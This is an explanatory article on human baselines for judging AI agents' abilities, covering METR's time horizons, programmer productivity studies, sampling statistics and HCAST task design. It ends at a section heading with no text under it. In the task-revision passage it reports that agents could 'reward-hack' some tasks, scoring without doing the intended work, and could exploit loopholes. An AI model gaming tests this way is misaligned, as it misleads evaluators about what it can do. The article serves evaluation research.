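# Human performance baselines for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks

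## What is a human baseline, and why does a claim about AI ability need one?

A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks that an AI system attempts. Researchers use it to compare the system's test results with human performance, for example to claim that a system repairs software as well as a newly hired engineer or finds security flaws faster than a professional tester. Such comparisons matter especially in software engineering, machine learning research and cybersecurity, because AI developers put much of their effort into these fields and several of the most serious risks that researchers attribute to AI depend on ability in them.

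Most of the systems now being tested are agents, which are AI models that run with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a control program that lets them work through a task in many steps. Evaluators test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. David Rein, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, described what usually happens to a benchmark in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the best models score about as high as the benchmark allows. At that point, called saturation, the scores no longer distinguish between strong systems.

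Computers usually grade programming benchmarks. A task might ask for a repair to faulty software, which a set of tests then marks as a pass or a fail. Automatic scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, and Rein cited it as one reason so much measurement is done in programming. It is far harder to write a program that judges the quality of a short story.

Baseliners are the people who attempt the tasks for comparison. They represent a larger group, called the reference population, which might be new hires at a technology company, the maintainers of a particular program or the winners of a hacking contest. The choice of population can greatly change the baseline. One of METR's simpler tasks is to write a short script that processes a small data file. Rein estimated that an experienced data scientist needs a few minutes for it and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. A person picked at random might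 never finish, but that result would be of little use because such people do not do this work.

A percentage on a benchmark depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. Removing the easy tasks could halve every score without making any agent worse. Testing people on the same tasks provides a fixed reference point outside the benchmark. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks from a neighbouring field, which tests models on questions about images, and only 49 of them had a human baseline. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for people, so readers of the other papers can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists what developers should disclose: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they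 had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

### Score, time and money

Evaluators compare agents with people on score, time and cost. Score is the share of tasks solved, or the quality of the result when results vary in quality. Time is how long an attempt takes. Cost is the wages for a person's attempt or the computing charges for an agent's.

An agent can do better than humans on one measure and worse on another, and improving one result can worsen the other. For example, an evaluator can often raise an agent's score by letting it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt, but this costs more.

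The time a human needs for a task is also used to measure how hard the task is. METR's "time horizon", for example, is the length of task, measured in human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. But time captures only one kind of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that someone who knows how to solve a certain kind of differential equation may take about as long to do so as to multiply 67 by 34 by hand, a couple of minutes, although far fewer people can solve the equation at all. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that almost nobody can solve, but they still failed at longer, more ordinary work, and METR hoped to capture that failure.

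### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. An agent solves 60, novices solve 20 on average, working professionals 55 and the best specialists 90. The times and costs below are also invented, but they show how results on the three scales can differ.

| Group | Tasks solved (of 100) | Time per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 4 hours | $100 | $500 |
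| Working professionals | 55 | 2 hours | $160 | $291 |
| Best specialists | 90 | 1 hour | $200 | $222 |
| Agent | 60 | 30 minutes | $240 | $400 |

The last column is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. The agent's 100 attempts cost $24,000 and produce 60 solutions, so each solution costs $400. Compared with the professionals, the agent scores slightly higher, takes a quarter of the time and costs over a third more per solution. The specialists score higher than the agent and cost less per solution, but they take longer. If the price of computing fell by half, the agent's cost per solution would drop to $200, the lowest of the four, even though its abilities had not changed.

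It is safe to say that the agent outperforms novices on this benchmark, and fair to say that it performs at about the level of a working professional. The evidence that it is *better* than professionals is weak, because a lead of five tasks in a hundred could easily be luck. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce) is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about seven percentage points. The benchmark would need nearly 800 tasks before a five-point lead amounted to two standard errors. The scores do not support a claim of expert or superhuman ability, since the specialists solved 30 more tasks than the agent. Whether "AI beats humans at programming" is true therefore depends on which group in the table the agent is compared with.

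The scores also don't show that the agent could take over a professional's tasks, even within the benchmark. If the agent solves 60 of the 100 tasks and a professional solves 55, at least 15 tasks must be solved by both, because 60 and 55 add up to 115. If they share only those 15, the professional can do 40 tasks that the agent cannot.

The specialists may have missed ten of the 100 tasks because they ran out of time or made mistakes, but some of the tasks may also have been faulty. Sometimes the instructions leave out a detail that the automatic tests check, or the answer key is wrong. Rein called the resulting limit a "noise ceiling", the point beyond which nobody can reasonably expect a model to go. If all ten missed tasks were faulty, the specialists solved every task that could be solved, and the agent solved 60 of 90, or 67%. An agent that scored 97 on the same benchmark would deserve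 suspicion, because it would have passed at least seven faulty tasks, perhaps after seeing the answer key in its training data. A baseline from capable people is therefore a better yardstick than a perfect score, because it gives a rough idea of where the real ceiling lies.

### Who relies on the comparison

AI companies rely on human baselines in their safety frameworks, which set out capability thresholds and the safeguards that each threshold calls for. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also discussed one of the thresholds in its 2026 share prospectus.

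The frameworks of the three leading American developers all describe automated AI research by comparing it with the work of human researchers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has two such levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.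 A doubled rate of AI progress would also meet the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to a system that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

Each of these passages uses the company's own staff as the reference population. Anthropic's and Google's also mention cost, and OpenAI's mentions time. The agent in the worked example would easily meet Anthropic's cost standard, since its solutions cost about 1.4 times those of a professional. The definitions lack a set of tasks and a score. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay published online, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show.

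The objection has force, as the history of Anthropic's thresholds shows. In 2024 the company was testing its models against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By 2025 one of its thresholds was the ability to automate entry-level AI research, and by 2026 that threshold had become the ability to replace its entire research staff. An evaluator can pay an expert to work for a day and record the result, but nobody can run a second copy of a company's research department as a control group. In February, before the newest threshold took effect, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out the previous one was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

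OpenAI's and Google's cybersecurity thresholds, by contrast, do not mention a human expert. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Google's threshold concerns "uplift", the extra capacity for high-impact attacks that people gain from using the model.

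### The case for measuring without people

A serious argument against human baselines is that some harms depend on what a system can do, not on how it ranks against people. An automated attack that shuts down a hospital's computers harms patients just as much if a human specialist could have done it faster. OpenAI's cyber threshold reflects this argument. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, and it immediately tightened security around the model. By September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as its *Path to Astra* records. The definition it used both times contains no comparison with a security professional.

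The argument is sound for deciding when to trigger safeguards, but judging how much danger a model *adds* requires some idea of what people can do without such models. OpenAI's own framework tracks a category of risk only if the same kind of attacker could not produce the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. Google defines uplift relative to a baseline without generative AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* takes a sensible middle course. A developer may leave out the human baseline, but should then explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

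A separate objection is that researchers can track progress perfectly well by comparing models with one another. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% lies two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% lies one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Many models have taken many of the same benchmarks, and a computer can therefore search for the values of C, D and α that best fit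 all the scores together. No person has to sit any of the tests. The method is cheap, and it copes with saturation, because models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together.

In November 2026 an important estimate relied on a measure of this kind. METR had spent months examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to AP (2026), its main finding was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimate came from the ECI. He gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide, and outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,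 as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a doubled rate of progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Days later, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In an assessment dated the day before, Anthropic had found that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. The doubling condition does not require the company to show that AI can replace its researchers.

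So a developer can declare a major threshold met without a human baseline, but it gives up, among other things, a fixed scale. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, a doubled year multiplies them by 81. Whether an index shows such a doubling depends on whether its units stay the same size. The ECI fixes its units by assuming a logistic curve. Other curves fit the scores about as well, though using one of them changes the broad picture little. A deeper weakness is that benchmark makers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time, so a change in how they choose tasks can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

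The larger loss is that ECI values are not anchored to human performance, whereas an IQ of 100 is the average of a human population. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale, and neither figure shows whether GPT-5 can do a junior engineer's job. An employer cannot tell from a ten-point gain whether to hand over a week's project, and a regulator cannot tell whether an amateur can now do what once took a specialist. Rein gave much the same reason for measuring tasks in human hours, saying that METR wanted a number directly connected to real work. In principle, the two approaches can be combined. Evaluators could time a few dozen engineers on the tasks that models at a given index value can just manage, and so link that value to hours of human work. They would need to repeat this only when models had moved well beyond that value.

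## Why is it hard to measure how well a software developer performs?

Researchers have timed programmers on set tasks since the 1960s, and the times have always varied widely, even among people with similar experience. Skill explains part of the variation, and much of the rest comes from working conditions, choice of tools or chance. An evaluator who tests only a few people can't easily tell these causes apart.

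### The 28-to-1 ratio

The most famous measurement of developer performance was a by-product of a debate about how programmers should use computers. In the 1960s, some worked "online", at a terminal that responded at once, while others worked "offline", handing in a job and waiting for the result. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested which arrangement let people find and fix errors faster.

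The main experiment had twelve programmers, with seven years' experience on average. Each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a 20-by-20-cell maze. Six debugged the algebra program online and the maze program offline, and the other six did the reverse. Debugging time ran from when a program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. Staff watched the programmers and checked the hours against daily logs.

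Participants debugged faster online, but the researchers thought the gaps between individuals were perhaps the more important practical finding. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the slowest took 26 hours and the fastest took 1. The researchers suggested that employers could save a great deal by detecting poor performers early. They tried to do this with a written test of programming knowledge. Its results agreed fairly well with the class grades of nine trainees in a second experiment, but showed no detectable correlation with the performance of the experienced group.

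The researchers acknowledged that they could generalise little, because there was no accepted way to classify programmers and choosing a typical programming problem presented "a baffling obstacle". The ratio became famous despite these limits and despite Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, which had already faulted an earlier report of the experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

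Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, re-examined the individual times and found two mistakes. The 28:1 ratio mixed online with offline programmers, although the offline group waited two hours for each run and the wait counted toward their times. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also used assembly language, in which programmers write out the computer's elementary instructions one by one, instead of the recommended higher-level language. Two of those three were the slowest of all, and without them the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

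Even a correct ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor measure, because it grows with the number of people tested: a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow or very fast. Prechelt proposed splitting a group into a slower and a faster half and comparing the median time of each. He applied this to 61 tasks from software experiments with 614 participants, and the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half. The slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Most participants were computer science students, and he warned that working programmers may differ somewhat more because their training is more mixed.

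Prechelt warned that in most of the experiments, some participants stopped before they had solved the task completely and correctly, so they saved time by doing worse work. The same warning applies to any timed baseline. Times for code review varied little, probably because reviewers can decide they are finished at almost any point. Differences in ability would then appear in the number of defects they found.

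### Ten times better than whom?

The 1968 study is also one source of the claim that some programmers, known as "10x programmers", are ten times as productive as others. *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, from the software training company Construx, cites it as the first of several studies to find tenfold differences among people with the same level of experience. Steve McConnell, who heads Construx, defended this research against the critic Laurent Bossavit in *Origins of 10X*. An essay in Communications of the ACM explains that the claim appeals to people in the field because many of them have met a colleague who seemed ten times better than everyone else, though they might struggle to say whether "better" meant smarter, faster or more productive.

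The measured gap between developers also depends on who is compared with whom. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) discusses an experiment in which the fastest person using Java took 3.8 hours and the slowest took 63, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median, and 2.55 between the 75th percentile and the 25th. Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, not ten times.

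The strongest evidence comes from paid or trained developers whose work had to meet a standard. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen combined four such data sets covering 21 tasks. He defined productivity as one divided by the time taken, so a person who needs half the time counts as twice as productive. The more productive half of the developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the other half. A developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th.

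A tenfold gap does appear in company records. Jørgensen cites a study that followed almost 200 programmers on one application for twelve years, in which the most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, or ten times as many per person as the rest. But some of those programmers worked on the application only part of the time, and they did not all do the same tasks. The study therefore makes it believable that some programmers in a company complete ten times as many tasks as their colleagues, but it is weak evidence that they would finish the same job ten times faster.

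### One person's good and bad days

A baseliner usually attempts a task once, so we need to know how far one attempt can be trusted. Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University describes unusually good data on this in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (SEI, 2020). The data came from a course that teaches developers to log their own time and errors. In his sample, 494 participants, most of them professionals, had each written the same ten small programs in C.

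Nichols ranked 494 people on each of ten programs. The slowest person could take 55 times as long as the fastest on a single program, but the same people were seldom at the extremes more than once. A typical participant's ranks spanned 249 places, about half the field. Of the 494, 482 were faster than average on at least one program and 415 were slower than average on at least one. Nichols attributed about half the variation to individuals performing differently from program to program. He thought even ten programs per person were barely enough to draw meaningful conclusions about individuals.

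Jørgensen analysed the same records with a statistical model that allows for some programs being harder than others, and estimated that 37% of the variation in performance came from the same person doing better at some times than at others. The share was 36% among twenty Norwegian professionals who each made five changes to a web system. An evaluator who tests each baseliner only once will therefore mistake some lucky people for experts.

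Nichols and Jørgensen also seem to disagree about where the extremes lie. Nichols traces most of the spread to a few very poor performances, while Jørgensen stresses a long tail of very productive developers. This disagreement comes largely from whether performance is measured as time or as speed. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours to finish a task, the slowest is the outlier in hours, four from the middle compared with two for the fastest. In tasks per hour, they score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the fastest is the outlier. On a logarithmic scale, the two are equally far from the middle because each differs from it by a factor of two, which is one reason researchers prefer logarithms for completion times.

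### The effect of the workplace

In the 1980s the consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran the Coding War Games, a series of programming contests between firms. Developers entered in pairs from the same company, but partners worked separately, without communicating. Each developer wrote and tested the same program in their own office during business hours. Prechelt reports that 166 professionals from 35 organisations took part in the 1984 round, and that the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. The contests grew over the years to more than 600 developers from 92 companies, according to Farnam Street.

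A Learning Day's *On Coding War Games and Private Workspaces* (2013) recounts that partners from the same company performed at much the same level, while experience and salary made little difference. It adds that 62% of the best performers said their workspace was acceptably private, while 76% of the worst said people interrupted them needlessly.

The University of St Andrews' *Benefits of individual offices* concludes that good conditions made programmers more than twice as productive as equally skilled people in poor ones. DeMarco and Lister's contests don't establish that the conditions caused the difference, because they did not assign offices at random, and a company that pays for quiet rooms may also hire more carefully. Whether offices or hiring explain the difference, a baseline that recruits everyone from one firm may describe the firm more than the profession. Asking people to work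 on an unfamiliar machine without their usual tools could also slow them down for reasons unrelated to skill.

### Counting output

Employers rarely have even this much information, because they seldom ask two people to do the same job. Joel on Software's *Hitting the High Notes* (2005) gives this as a reason why hard data on large projects are scarce. Managers have often counted output instead, but each of the usual counts has a known fault.

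Measuring output by lines of code rewards longer programs. The twelve programmers in the 1968 study all solved the same algebra problem, with programs that ranged from 1,050 to 6,137 machine instructions. Measured by size, the longest program would count as almost six times as much work as the shortest, although both passed the same tests. The number of commits, the batches of changes that a developer saves to a shared codebase, depends heavily on habit, since one person may save ten small batches where another saves a single large one. A ticket, an entry in a team's list of work to be done, can stand for a spelling correction or a month of redesign.

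Function points were meant to avoid rewarding longer code. They measure what a program does for its users by counting things such as inputs, outputs and stored files and weighting each for complexity. Padding the code therefore does not raise the count, but neither does repairing a broken function, even though repairs make up much of a developer's job. Jørgensen accepts that such measures may give some indication of productivity, but objects that researchers have not agreed on a definition of the amount of software that would allow a fair comparison between individuals, teams or projects.

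Rewarding people for any of these counts makes performance even harder to measure. Third Bit's *Why Should You Care What Researchers Found?* cites Goodhart's law, the idea that people who know how they are evaluated work towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Developers paid by the line write more lines, and developers rewarded for closing tickets close them without fixing the underlying problem.

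### DORA, SPACE and the McKinsey dispute

Two widely used frameworks try to avoid these faults. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, studies how well teams deliver software. Its four original measures are how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure, and how quickly the team restores service afterwards. A team can't look good simply by rushing, because the last two measures penalise carelessness.

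SPACE, which Nicole Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021, is broader. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Forsgren and colleagues advise managers to combine measures from at least three of the five, so that they don't mistake a rise in activity for an improvement when it comes at the expense of, say, well-being. Neither framework yields a number that an evaluator could compare with an agent's score. DORA's figures depend on a company's release process and on the whole team, and a job satisfaction survey has no equivalent for agents.

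McKinsey's August 2023 article *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* argued that companies could also assess individual developers, and proposed adding several measures to DORA and SPACE. One was the share of time developers spend in the "inner loop" of writing, building and testing code, rather than on meetings, integration and other surrounding work. Another, "contribution analysis", examines what each person contributes to a team's backlog of tasks. McKinsey, a consultancy, argued that software had become too important for executives to manage without such information, which could reveal waste, such as a company's best programmers losing time to coordination.

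The programmers Kent Beck and Gergely Orosz replied to McKinsey within weeks. They described software work as running from effort to output (such as a new feature), then to outcome (customers behave differently) and finally to impact (the company earns more). They argued that nearly all the metrics McKinsey added measure effort or output, which are the easiest to count and to game. Another programmer, Dan North, described a colleague whose individual productivity score was zero because he spent his days working with teammates on their tasks. North thought this colleague made the team much stronger.

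McKinsey had a point that managers already judge individual developers, often on worse evidence. But its critics were right about the measures, because a score based on coding time or completed items gives no credit for the work of the colleague in North's story. Experiments avoid part of this difficulty by giving everyone the same task and the same tests, so that only the time varies. Human baselines usually work the same way. They provide little information about how much a developer helps others or whether the right feature was built.

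### How far estimates miss

When nobody has timed a task, evaluators sometimes use an expert estimate. Developers routinely estimate their own work, and researchers have compared many of those estimates with the actual results. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found that 60% to 80% overran their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was usually 30% to 40%.

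Individual estimates are less consistent than those averages suggest. In a 2007 experiment, Stein Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven software professionals estimate sixty tasks over three months, without telling them that six of the tasks appeared twice. The same person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average. Developers can also misjudge how long finished work took, including how much time AI saved them.

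Optimism doesn't explain all of a typical overrun. A task can take several times longer than expected but never less than zero hours, so a few very long tasks pull the average above the median. If times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve once they are converted to logarithms) with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average is e^(0.8²/2), or 1.38, times the median. A planner who correctly gave every task its median time would still run 38% over in total. SEI advises managers to start critical work early, because almost half the time it will take longer than expected, "sometimes much longer".

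The average project overrun of 30% to 40% probably understates the error in a time estimate for a single benchmark task. Over a whole project, tasks that finish early partly offset those that run late, and a team in trouble can drop features to stay near its budget. Neither applies when one expert guesses how long a stranger would need for one task.

### How many baseliners are enough?

The spread in completion times determines how precisely a few baseliners can fix the human time for a task. Suppose that log times follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, in natural logarithms. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of n people's times, which means averaging the logarithms and converting back. The 95% confidence interval for the typical time then runs from the geometric mean divided by a factor F to the geometric mean multiplied by F, where

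F = e^(1.96σ/√n).

With σ = 0.8 and three baseliners, the exponent is 1.96 × 0.8/√3 = 0.905, and F is about 2.5. Using twelve baseliners, four times as many, only halves the exponent to 0.453, and F is about 1.6. If three baseliners take 2, 4 and 8 hours, their geometric mean is 4 hours, but the typical time could plausibly be between 1.6 and 9.9 hours. An agent that finished the task in two hours might be twice as fast as a typical developer, or slightly slower.

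A standard deviation of 0.8 is a cautious assumption. It implies that someone at the slow quartile takes almost three times as long as someone at the fast quartile, whereas Prechelt usually found a ratio of about two. The variances that Jørgensen reports imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the Norwegian professionals and 0.59 for Nichols's 494 programmers.

| Standard deviation of log times | F with 3 baseliners | F with 12 | F with 50 |
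|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Norwegian professionals) | 1.66 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| 0.59 (Nichols's programmers) | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.80 (cautious assumption) | 2.47 | 1.57 | 1.25 |

It is uncertain which row suits a modern benchmark. Jørgensen associates more complex tasks with wider spreads, based partly on one small web project that took sixteen developers an average of 41 hours. Prechelt looked at far more tasks, though mostly short ones, and saw no sign that longer work produced more variation. Baseliners with mixed backgrounds would probably vary more than people who had all just taken the same course.

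The formula also makes small samples look more precise than they are, because it treats σ as known. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same three people must replace 1.96 with 4.30, the value from Student's t-distribution. If their times had a standard deviation of 0.8, F would rise from 2.5 to more than 7. With twelve people, it would rise only from about 1.6 to 1.7. Using a value of σ from earlier studies is therefore reasonable when baseliners are scarce, provided the evaluator says so.

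Averaging over many tasks reduces uncertainty less when the same people attempt them all. Jørgensen's variances for Nichols's programmers are 0.22 between people and 0.13 within one person. With these variances, if thirty different people each make one attempt on a benchmark of ten tasks, three to a task, the typical time across the benchmark is uncertain by a factor of about 1.24. If three people each do all ten tasks, the number of attempts is the same but the factor is 1.73, because if those three happen to be slow, they will tend to be slow on every task.

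Adding more baseliners reduces only the random error. On the hardest task in one of Jørgensen's data sets, 15 of 100 hired professionals produced an acceptable solution. Those 15 developers' times were close together, with only 26% more productivity at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. The formula would give a very precise answer from those 15 times, but that answer would leave out the 85 developers who could not do the task.

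## How does an evaluator build a baseline from scratch, and how well is it usually done?

To build a human baseline, an evaluator has to write tasks that people and agents can both attempt, recruit people with the right skills, time them and decide which attempts count. METR's HCAST suite (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is a useful example because METR has explained most of these steps, including several that went wrong. The suite contains 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR collected 563 human attempts at them, which took over 1,500 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 97 of the tasks and describes how METR timed people on them.

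### Writing and testing the tasks

METR paid outside contributors for some of its tasks. In *Bounty*, an early call for contributions, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally for some that would take more than 20. It also wanted to be able to trust that when an agent failed, it was because the agent lacked ability and not because the task had a bug.

A contributor with an idea then wrote a detailed plan. According to METR's *Specification*, the plan could cover the instructions, the available files and outside resources, the steps needed, the likely bottlenecks and the scoring rule. It could also estimate the time and money a person would need, so some tasks had an expert estimate before anyone timed them.

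Each finished HCAST task has instructions, which run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and any code, data or documentation needed to do it. A program scores the result between 0 and 1. Many tasks are scored only 0 or 1, and for the rest METR sets a target score that counts as success. People and agents can complete every task in a text terminal, because agents at the time handled text much better than images.

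Next, someone has to try the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* explains that the first version often has bugs. An important file may be missing, which makes the task impossible, or a loophole may let an agent cheat. METR therefore usually required a trial run, in which a person attempted the task with the same resources an agent would have. Without one, an evaluator could easily mistake a broken task for a hard one, because both lead to failure.

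Trial runs did not catch every problem. In January 2026 METR revised the 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues had used, which combined HCAST tasks with others. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, or two in five altogether. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, and tasks that agents could easily "reward-hack", meaning score well without doing the intended work. A tester who is trying to do the task as intended may never notice such a loophole. METR also revised the human time for 26 tasks.

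### Finding the right people

METR hired contractors who worked professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid applicants to complete an assessment task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours.

The reference population was people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone already familiar with a project would often be much faster.

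METR staff matched people to tasks by hand and sometimes made poor matches. Rein told Filan that a baseliner might have the right background but never have used a tool the task required. Such a failure reflects the poor match more than the task's difficulty.

### Giving people and agents the same conditions

HCAST baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the agents, through METR's evaluation software, Vivaria. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating, and it threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It generally gave baseliners the same instructions as the agents, and asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

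Giving people and models the same instructions can take extra work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, a widely used evaluation program that METR adopted in place of Vivaria in 2026. Inspect includes a tool for human baselines, documented in UK AISI's *Human Agent*, that gives a person the same task, isolated computer and scoring program as a model. The tool works properly only if the task's own text contains the full instructions. Many existing tasks do not meet this requirement because their developers put part of the instructions in the program that controls the agent. One set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security puzzles in which the solver looks for a hidden string, needed rewriting before people could use it. An evaluator who overlooked the missing instructions would be timing people on a vaguer task than the agent received.

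Baseliners can also start and stop the clock in Inspect, which keeps breaks out of the recorded time, although people can keep thinking about the problem during a break. Another option, which AISI leaves off by default, lets them check their score before they submit a final answer. Testing guesses against the scoring program makes the task easier, so an evaluator who turns this option on for people should give agents the same help.

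The two organisations also record people's work differently. Inspect records the terminal session, which shows every command a person typed but not an AI chatbot open in another window. METR's screen recordings would show the chatbot, but someone has to watch them to notice it.

### One task, from instructions to recorded time

In one HCAST task, munge_data, the baseliner writes a short Python program that converts data from one format to another. The baseliner has to work out the conversion rules from example files. The scoring program then marks the submission as a success or failure.

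METR lists the human time for munge_data as 56 minutes. When a task has successful attempts, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. Suppose three people had solved munge_data in 35, 56 and 90 minutes. The geometric mean would be 56 minutes, even if a fourth person had given up after three hours.

Recorded times include more than the work itself. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent over a quarter of their time looking up or recalling things they had once known, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

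The usual setup added between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which would make up much of the measured time for tasks that take only seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore had METR employees do these tasks on a purpose-built web page. The clock started after the employee had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

### How pay affects the times

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice, gives a base rate of $100 an hour, which METR had recently raised. There were two bonuses, both tied to the average number of hours that baseliners needed to finish the task. Anyone who succeeded earned an extra $50 for each of those hours, and the fastest person to succeed earned a further $100 for each. For a task that takes four hours on average, the payments for four hours of work would be:

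| Result | Base pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and is the fastest | $400 | $200 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Succeeds but is not the fastest | $400 | $200 | $0 | $600 |
| Fails while someone else succeeds | $400 | $0 | $0 | $400 |

If nobody succeeded, the baseliners shared the speed bonus equally. On tasks with a range of possible scores, the bonus went to the highest scorer.

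The speed bonus gives baseliners a financial reason to hurry. People who earn only an hourly wage have none, and if they have no other work waiting, they earn more by going slowly. In the example, being fastest is worth as much as four more hours of base pay. But the bonus also turns the task into a race, and some baseliners probably skipped checks that they would have made in their own jobs.

The success bonus could make it more profitable to quit a task than to finish it, which METR did not want. A baseliner who has spent three hours on the four-hour task might expect three more hours to give a 20% chance of solving it. The expected success bonus is 20% of $200, or $40, which is about $13 an hour. A new task that takes two hours on average, with a 70% chance of success, offers an expected bonus of $70, or $35 an hour. Base pay is the same either way, so the baseliner earns more by switching.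 Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payments encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Some outside contributors had the opposite incentive, to report longer times. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor describes having to recruit a tester for a task they had written. METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner solved the task, so those reported hours became METR's main evidence for how long it takes a human. The contributor insists that both of them were honest but is uneasy that the payments rewarded exaggeration. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which cannot both be right.

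### When people give up, run out of time or fail

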